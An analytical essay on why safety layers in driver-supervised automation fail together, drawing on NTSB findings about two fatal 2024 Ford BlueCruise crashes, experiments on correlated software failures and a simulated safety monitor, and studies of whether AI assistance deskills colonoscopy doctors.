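Uber also made Volvo's AEB work alongside its software by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would have priority in different circumstances. The fix therefore took at most nine months. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and made the software retain an object's path when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. This result is encouraging, but Uber had revised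 the software knowing exactly how it had failed.

Nobody can tell from the later tests which change helped most, because Uber made so many at once. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph (40 km/h), which alone shortens the stopping distance under hard braking from 29 metres to 9.

By 2026, several companies had moved from supervising their cars from inside to running them with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin started in June 2025 with an observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025), and by August 2026 the cars appeared to be running without one (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).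 Amazon's Zoox has federal approval to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

Uber is following a more gradual path with the software company Nuro and the carmaker Lucid. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro began testing their robotaxi on public roads in December 2025 with an operator in the driver's seat. Nuro also tested it without a driver on a closed course before the companies announced driverless tests on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area on 24 November 2026. They plan to carry employees first and open the service to the public in early 2027.

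Companies still use test drivers for riskier work. Tesla's Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, and the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (2026). Remote operators now do some of the supervision. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) interprets federal crash reports as showing that remote operators intervened five times. They can help a stopped car that can't determine how to proceed, but they would struggle with a hazard like the one in Tempe, where even an attentive person in the driver's seat would have had only 2 to 4 seconds to start responding.

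## The 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes: driver, automation and emergency braking failed together

Uber had switched off automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the Tempe car, but in two fatal crashes in early 2024, AEB was on and still did not brake. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's driver-supervised automation, in hands-free mode. Each hit a stationary car on a motorway at night, one at 75 mph (120 km/h) in San Antonio on 24 February and the other at 72 mph (117 km/h) in Philadelphia on 3 March. Three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the software braked or steered before impact.

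### Which function used which sensor

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. Forward collision warning and AEB run alongside it. A Mach-E has only two kinds of forward-facing sensor, a camera at the top of the windscreen and radars behind the front bumper, so all four functions depend on the same few devices.

| Function | Forward sensors | What it did in these crashes |
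|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | Camera, which detects the lane lines | Kept working, and so kept the car in the blocked lane |
| Adaptive cruise control | Radar, camera or both (the NTSB mentions only "vehicle sensors") | Held its speed, because above 65 mph (105 km/h) it ignores vehicles it has never registered as moving |
| AEB | Radar and camera combined | Never requested braking, which requires the highest of six confidence levels |
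| Forward collision warning | The same combination, or radar alone for moving objects | Requested an alert in the last 0.2 seconds in Philadelphia; left no record in San Antonio |

Ford chose the 65 mph rule because false alarms are more likely at long range, and sudden braking on a motorway endangers the traffic behind. Under this rule, BlueCruise would not have slowed for either stationary car even if the sensors had detected it perfectly, so only AEB or the driver could have stopped the Ford.

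The owner's manual warns that adaptive cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the rule that made drivers entirely responsible for avoiding stopped cars when traveling above 65 mph.

### San Antonio: one second of looking ahead

The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions to a charging station when he hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 80 metres, so he had more than nine seconds to notice the Honda and start braking.

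In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (One passage in the NTSB's report gives the time he looked at the road as 0.4 seconds, but the report's list of individual glances adds up to 1.0.)

Ford's driver monitoring system, a camera on the steering column, classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The system alerts drivers after they have looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the count. His longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds.

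The system had detected him looking away earlier and alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and he still had 5.6 seconds before he needed to brake hard. He must have looked up at least briefly, but by five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. A stricter timer would have given him more alerts, but he had already received one early enough to avoid the crash.

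Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was on but did not request braking, which the NTSB takes to mean that it detected no hazard. The module that should have stored the camera and radar readings saved nothing from the crash, so nobody can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or registered it with too little confidence.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, a phone and 27 mph over the limit

In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 3:16 am, in a work zone with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra, who were outside their cars or getting out, both died.

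The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A second test found cannabis, but nobody recorded when that sample was taken, so it is weak evidence of her state at the time. An image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her hand around a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system classed her, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds.

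This time the module did store what the forward sensors registered:

| Seconds before impact | Combined radar and camera reading |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved out of the lane |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | The same vehicle, still at confidence 0; the software requests a warning |

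The camera never identified a threat, even though a low-resolution image it saved one second before impact shows the Elantra and what looks like a person beside it. The NTSB therefore thinks the late detection came from radar alone. Even if AEB had braked hard at that point, it would have reduced the impact speed by only about 10 km/h.

The driver's drinking and the breakdown that blocked the lane had nothing to do with automation. Her phone use is harder to classify, because people also text while driving by hand, but holding a phone in front of your face is much easier when software is steering. She chose to drive far above the limit, but her speed isn't entirely separate from automation either. The car could adjust its cruising speed to the posted limit, but Ford didn't require drivers to use that function with BlueCruise, and the function would have let her set a speed up to 20 mph over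 the limit anyway.

Boredom from long, uneventful supervision is an unlikely explanation. The driver had switched BlueCruise on only 1 minute 43 seconds before the crash, and the hands-free mode had been on for 1 minute 26 seconds. She seems more like the Tesla owners who relaxed as soon as they turned Autopilot on than like Bainbridge's operators, whose attention faded over half an hour.

### What made the layers fail together

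The driver's choice of speed did the most to link the failures in Philadelphia, because it weakened every layer of protection. At 71 mph, the shape of the road let her see the Elantra for about five seconds before reaching it, and perhaps less, because the Genesis may have blocked part of her view. To stop in time, she had to start braking at least 2.3 seconds before reaching the Elantra. At 45 mph, she would have seen it for nearly eight seconds, adaptive cruise control could have responded to a stationary car, and AEB would have been operating at a speed at which the Mach-E had done well in tests.

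Adaptive cruise control and AEB can fail together because they share sensors and because Ford designed both to avoid false alarms. Both have to distinguish a stopped car from a bridge, and Ford set both to do nothing when that is difficult. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of such systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at high speed. A second radar of the same type would not have removed this problem, though a sensor that fails under different conditions might have.

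The formula for joint failure shows how much this can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard in 50 is a stationary car on a dark motorway at more than 65 mph:

| | Stationary car, night, high speed (2%) | All other hazards (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation misses | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| AEB misses | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.215 |
| Both miss | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.021 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.0064, less than a third of the true rate. AEB catches nearly 79% of all hazards in this example, but only 30% of those the automation misses. An engineer who applied AEB's record as a backup for human drivers to BlueCruise would badly overestimate how much protection AEB adds.

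That leaves the supervisor as the only layer that doesn't depend on the forward sensors.

### Did the supervisors fail because the software did?

Premise 2, that software fails for different reasons than people do, holds for both crashes if we consider only the immediate causes. One driver was reading a map and the other was drunk and probably looking at a phone, while the software could not confirm that a stationary object was a car. The driver and the software still failed together in both crashes. The premise doesn't apply to the two software layers, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, because they had much the same weakness.

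The crashes support premise 5, that supervisors tend to miss what the software misses, less than they first appear to. The software's failure to detect the car ahead did not cause either driver to stop paying attention. Both had received alerts for looking away well before the final seconds. The San Antonio driver would probably have missed many other things that appeared in his lane, most of which the software would have handled.

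The premise could still be right in two ways. First, the same roads may relax the driver and cause the software to fail. The NTSB notes that drivers sometimes disengage where they see little risk. On an almost empty motorway, a driver may be tempted to read a map while BlueCruise travels too fast to respond to a stopped car.

The other is that a quick look may not be enough when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched brief road clips. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. If software handles nearly everything, a supervisor who glances up will rarely need to act, and may miss a hazard even while looking at it.

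In both crashes, the driver just ahead of the Ford avoided the stopped car. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes just in time. In Philadelphia, the Genesis driver swerved around the Elantra, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, but was unhurt. These cases show that people could see the hazards and that avoiding them wasn't easy. They can't show that people driving by hand usually succeed, because the Ford would have met a different scene if either driver had hit the stopped car.

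Like the Tempe crash, these two crashes were selected because every layer failed, and even fully independent layers sometimes fail together. NHTSA has received several reports of similar near-misses, according to a statement quoted in The Verge Today's *The NHTSA is looking further into Ford’s BlueCruise*. In some of those, a supervisor presumably caught what the software had missed. Nobody can tell whether supervisors do unusually badly on these hazards without knowing how often that happened. The dependence between AEB and adaptive cruise control is better established because it follows from how Ford designed them.

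### Would the drivers have been safer driving by hand?

AEB would probably not have prevented either crash in a car without BlueCruise. It was on in both crashes and nothing suggested a fault, but the NTSB concluded that a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed was likely beyond its capabilities. A person driving by hand at the same speed who looked at the same map or phone at the same moments would probably have crashed too. AEB roughly halves rear-end crashes on average, but its coverage here may have been close to zero.

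Because the backstop helps so little, the choice between the two designs depends almost entirely on premise 1, that people who keep driving stay attentive. The San Antonio driver's last five seconds don't settle this, because people who steer by hand also glance at maps for 1.6 seconds at a time. His earlier behaviour is better evidence. To trigger each alert, he had to look away for at least five seconds straight, while the car travelled about 170 metres. Few people would do that twice in half a minute while steering at 75 mph. He would probably have looked up more often if he had been driving, and he had plenty of time to see the Honda.

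The NTSB's chair applies the same reasoning to her own driving. In remarks the NTSB published, she said she often uses adaptive cruise control but avoids lane centring because she knows she would get distracted.

The case is weaker for the Philadelphia driver. Having to steer might have kept her off the phone, but she would still have been drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, with at most a few seconds to react.

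Better automatic emergency braking would help under either design. The coming federal standard requires cars to brake early enough to stop from 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that the same braking, at the higher speed of the San Antonio crash, would have cut the speed at impact to about 39 mph and the chance of a serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

### What a driver monitoring system cannot see

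The monitoring camera reported an attentive driver before both crashes, for different reasons. In San Antonio it measured the driver's gaze correctly, but the rule for interpreting that gaze was poor. In Philadelphia the measurement was probably wrong.

To check this, NTSB investigators put a driver in a parked Mach-E in the position shown in the crash image and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The test driver was three inches taller than the woman who crashed, so the geometry may not match exactly. The test shows that she could have used a phone without an alert, but not that she did.

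Europe already has better rules. To earn top safety ratings from Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, a car must alert a driver who looks away from the road for three seconds. It must also detect repeated glances away that total 10 seconds within any 30, and the driver must look at the road for two full seconds to reset that count. The San Antonio driver's glances at the road, of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, would not have reset it. Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

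These rules would close the gaps that the two crashes exposed, but they still rely on tracking where a driver looks. Ford's system was not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness, and tracking gaze would not have caught the Volvo test drivers' mistake.

### Keeping AEB on, and what has happened since

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn AEB off while BlueCruise was running. Neither driver in these crashes had done so, but turning AEB off matters for hazards it can detect. In the invented example above, it would raise the share of hazards left to the supervisor by over 40%, from 2.1% to 3.0%, when the supervisor is likely to be less attentive than a driver. AEB is therefore worth keeping on, even though its errors depend heavily on the automation's.

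The NTSB recommended that Ford require AEB whenever BlueCruise is on in its new vehicles, and that it limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. It asked Ford and NHTSA for driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, and alerts drivers sooner. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph, and the NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on supervised automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle.

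The NTSB also wants carmakers to equip cars to report crashes automatically and to record what the automation was doing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes to NHTSA's database on supervised automation and Tesla reported 2,439. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to the fact that Tesla's cars transmit crash data and Ford's mostly don't. Until carmakers adopt automatic reporting and better recording, the database can't show how often a supervisor and software fail together, or which company's design makes this more likely.

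Ford had already changed one of the features the NTSB criticised. The crashed cars ran BlueCruise 1.0, and ArcaMax reports that drivers must have AEB on to use version 1.4 or later. According to Shepardson, Ford told Reuters that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". KVIA reports that Ford also pointed out that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's account, because ignoring stationary cars when travelling above 65 mph was a design choice.

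NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. When the NTSB announced its findings in March 2026, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending and promised to review the NTSB's recommendations.

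## An experiment on multiplying separately measured failure rates

Crashes in which every layer fails, like the two BlueCruise ones, are so rare that measuring their rate directly takes an enormous amount of driving. Measuring each layer's failure rate separately and multiplying the rates would take far less. Suppose a company's driving software makes a dangerous mistake once in a million kilometres, and tests show that an emergency brake catches 99% of such mistakes. Multiplying gives one crash per 100 million kilometres, an estimate that requires only a few million kilometres of driving. After updating the software, the company could remeasure how often it makes dangerous mistakes and reuse the 99%.

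Multiplying the failure rates works only if the brake catches the same share of mistakes no matter which mistakes the software makes. Engineers once made a similar assumption about software diversity, in which separate teams write programs for the same job.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In *N-version programming*, those programs vote on each result, and the argument for this method assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

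Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, so shared teachers are a poor explanation for the shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

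Supporters of N-version programming objected that students had written the programs without a rigorous process. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. They also pointed out that they had concluded only that the failures weren't independent, which doesn't make voting useless.

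Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

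Letting three of these programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

### A learning driver and a fixed monitor

A driver and an emergency brake do different jobs, often with different sensors, so one might expect their mistakes to overlap less than those of voting programs, which all do the same job. Terrosi and colleagues built a simulation to see whether a brake's coverage stays the same when the driver it backs up improves.

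The driver was a neural network that learned by trial and error to drive a car around a simulated town. The backup was a safety monitor that ran conventional code and did not learn. It used a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on each object, and it braked if the car came too close to stop safely. The network did not use the lidar, so it shared no sensor with the monitor.

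Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training. They tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the drive, action for action, with the monitor running, and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

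Replaying the drive showed, for each crash, whether the monitor would have prevented it. Driving the route again with the monitor on might not have shown this, because a single needless stop could have made the car reach a junction ten seconds later and never meet the same hazard.

These are the results at the default level of traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
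|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. As a result, with the monitor on, the stage 5 network crashed slightly more often than the stage 2 network. With twice as many other vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

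Averaged over the four levels of traffic, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A company that had measured coverage at stage 2 and then retested only the network would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Testing the monitor in heavier traffic would not have revealed the problem, because coverage for the stage 2 network stayed between 0.73 and 0.76 at every level of traffic. Switching to the stage 5 network lowered coverage by 14 to 19 percentage points.

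### Why the better network was no safer

Over 1,000 km in default traffic, the stage 2 network would have crashed 500 times without help, and the monitor prevented 380 of those crashes. The stage 5 network would have crashed 290 times, and the monitor prevented 165. Training removed 210 would-be crashes, but the monitor also prevented 215 fewer, so the crashes it could not prevent went from 120 to 125. On balance, the network had learned to avoid the crashes that the monitor was already preventing.

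If training had only removed mistakes, coverage could have fallen to zero without causing any extra crashes. The car becomes less safe only if the mistakes the monitor can't catch become more common, so the stage 5 network must have made some of those mistakes more often than the stage 2 network did.

Bloomfield and colleagues had already seen retraining introduce new errors in a different task, detecting attacks in computer traffic. Retraining raised their network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but out of 170,603 test cases, the network got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. They warned that retraining a car's camera system might create new failures that it shares with the car's lidar, though they had not tested this.

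### How far the result goes

Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that such "nasty surprises" can happen, but doesn't show whether they are common or rare in real cars. Their car was very unsafe, since even the stage 5 network crashed about every 3.4 km without the monitor. They also left out crashes that needless braking might cause and did not distinguish a scrape from a fatal collision.

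The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the small increase at the default traffic level could easily be due to chance. The drop in coverage is harder to dismiss as chance because it appears at all four levels of traffic.

Reversals were also uncommon. There are 40 ways to pair two training stages at the same level of traffic, and in 34 of them, the network that crashed less on its own also crashed less with the monitor. Improving the driver usually made the car safer, but when coverage fell, it helped less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

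Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver. Doing so gives up most of the savings that made multiplying attractive. But getting coverage wrong could also have serious consequences. In the mathematical models that Popov (2026) describes in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, unreliable safety monitors had the largest effect on a car's safety.

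### What carries over to a human driver

The estimate that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of rear-end crashes also depends on how often the drivers used their phones, were tired or drove in bad weather.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers without AEB would cause 100 crashes. Seventy come from inattention, and AEB prevents 60% of them. Thirty involve hazards that are hard to see, and AEB prevents 20% of those. Its coverage is 48%, and 52 crashes remain. If a driver monitoring system then halves the crashes from inattention, coverage falls to about 42%. An engineer who still assumed 48% would expect 34 crashes to remain, but there would be 38. (US crash records showed no difference in AEB's effectiveness between distracted drivers and others, so the real drop could be smaller.)

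The car is still safer than before in this example, because the hard-to-see crashes didn't become more common. This is probably usual with people. Getting someone to look up from a phone shouldn't give them new ways to crash, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour everywhere at once. The reversal in the simulation is therefore less likely when software backs up a human driver.

The experiment also can't show whether people come to rely on a backstop, because the network's actions were fixed before the researchers switched the monitor on.

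The result applies more directly to supervised automation, where the first layer is software that its maker keeps updating. An update might fix frequent, obvious mistakes, such as drifting over a lane line, and leave a rare one, such as failing to slow for a stopped car at night. A supervisor who caught 95% of the old version's mistakes could then catch a much smaller share of the new version's while being just as attentive. This would look much like complacency, so anyone testing premise 4, that attention falls as software improves, has to rule it out by showing supervisors of both versions the same hazards.

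### Laboratory hazards and the missing correlation

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, also multiplies miss rates, in this case for AI that checks people's work. The paper responds to a test of how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's creators judged the models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour argues that they should have asked how much a model adds to a human researcher. In Radpour's example, the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%. Radpour multiplies these rates to get only 8% of hazards missed by both.

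The general point is right, since a mediocre checker can still catch things that a person overlooks. But the 8% is correct only if the AI misses 40% of the hazards that the researcher missed. Its miss rate over all hazards doesn't settle that:

| Share of the researcher's misses that the AI also misses | Hazards both miss | Reduction compared with the researcher alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 8% | 60% |
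| 60% | 12% | 40% |
| 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | None |

Every row is compatible with a researcher who misses 20% of all hazards and an AI that misses 40%. The joint rate could also be lower than 8%, or even zero if the AI caught everything the researcher missed. The two averages alone allow any joint rate from 0 to 20%.

Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects the errors of an AI that only gives advice to be largely unrelated to people's lapses of attention. This is plausible when a tired researcher forgets to close a valve, but much less so when a bottle is mislabelled, because the label would mislead both the researcher and the AI.

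The 8% also depends on the researcher heeding every correct warning and staying as careful as before. If the researcher ignored a quarter of the correct warnings about hazards they had missed, 11% of hazards would get through instead of 8%. If having the AI made the researcher miss 50% of hazards instead of 20%, the AI's benefit would disappear, even with independent errors.

### Measuring whether a human check is independent

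Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure what Radpour assumes. The paper is about software security, where AI models increasingly write code, defend it and test it for flaws. To find out whether a checker's errors are independent of those of the program that wrote the code, Ghanem would compare how often the checker misses flaws the program introduced with how often it misses flaws that someone planted independently. If the first rate divided by the second is 1, the errors are independent. A higher ratio means that the checker misses the program's flaws more often than the planted ones. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the program or the checker changes, which is also the lesson of the driving simulation.

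The checker can be a person. Ghanem expects a person to share fewer errors with an AI model than another model would, because people learn in different ways from different material. But this has to be measured for each pairing, and the way an organisation arranges the review can easily destroy the independence. Someone who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions and overlook the same flaw. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) shows that any number of reviewers can provide no more independent evidence than one if they all rely on the same faulty data.

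Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem predicts that seeing the machine's verdict first makes errors more correlated, but the paper reports no new experiment and the prediction remains untested. The endoscopy study described earlier gives it some indirect support, because doctors made more errors after seeing the AI's wrong answers. But those doctors had already committed to a diagnosis, so recording a judgement first doesn't fully protect the final decision.

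Drivers have no time to write anything down, but when software backs them up, they still judge the hazard first. A driver who supervises the software has to overrule a decision it has already made.

Researchers could measure how often supervisors fail to overrule the software by planting faults, as Volvo did with its stationary car and garbage bag. This would be dangerous in real traffic, so the measurements have to come from test tracks and simulators, where people may be more alert than on the way home from work.

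## Colonoscopy with AI assistance: whether a backstop weakens human skill

Human drivers change more slowly than the previous section's network, which changed with every round of training, but the case for a software backstop still assumes that people who stay in charge stay skilled. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for and removing adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In some clinics, AI now analyses the camera's video and marks anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still moves the camera, chooses where to look and decides what each mark means.

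### Nineteen doctors with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how well 19 doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after AI became routine at their clinics. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after it, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction so that the doctors could get used to the AI.

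| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, on days with the AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, on days with the AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The main result is the drop of 6.0 percentage points between the first two rows (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which come from 1,443 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The drop matters because patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, though chance could explain that difference.

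The missing adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

The drop was also very uneven. In the two clinics that started with the highest detection rates, the combined rate fell from 35% to 25%. In the other two it fell from 22% to 20%. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If a group had an unusually good autumn by luck, its rate would have fallen that winter with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the clinics that started highest.

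### What else changed that winter

The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study. The increase happened mainly because Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included only diagnostic examinations, so some of the extra work replaced screening that had never been counted. But the suspension could also have changed which patients came in, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of them had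 been referred.

Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the group was also slightly younger, and detection should be lower in younger patients. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't tell whether doctors hurried or looked just as long and saw less.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The study's 734 AI-assisted examinations come to about 39 per doctor, which seems far too few to erase decades of practice but might be enough to change how someone scans a screen. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the growths.

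The Hospitalist quotes Budzyń and Romańczyk as saying that the size and consistency of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in December 2025, when they replied to several letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In the reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that better trials had to establish whether the effect was genuine.

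### Later studies found no lasting loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial in which each doctor performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

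| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is possible. The less experienced doctors were still learning the job, which could have hidden a loss.

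Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the effect fades once doctors stop using AI, it would be more a habit than a lost skill. The trials also measured different things, and if the Polish doctors were mostly overlooking very small adenomas, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would not show it.

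A three-year study at one Japanese centre is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because its doctors also kept switching between working with and without AI, yet their detection without it did not decline. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of the examination rooms and analysed data from 4,712 matched patients. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out that the research team included developers of the AI.

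Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different concern about the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that AI may draw attention from serious growths to trivial ones. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers are small and the patients weren't randomised. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across. A doctor is unlikely to overlook something that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen, so differences between the patients seem a more likely explanation.

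### Measuring a backstop against a weakened baseline

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, comparing their results with and without AI exaggerates its benefit. In Poland, the detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterwards it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so comparing only the later rates makes AI look beneficial even though both were below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same problem inflated the gain found in earlier randomised trials, which averaged 8.1 percentage points.

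Comparing clinics that have AI with clinics that have never had it avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 US veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 points between the two changes. The earlier trials found a larger difference, which would be expected if their baselines were too low, but differences in doctors and patients could also explain it.

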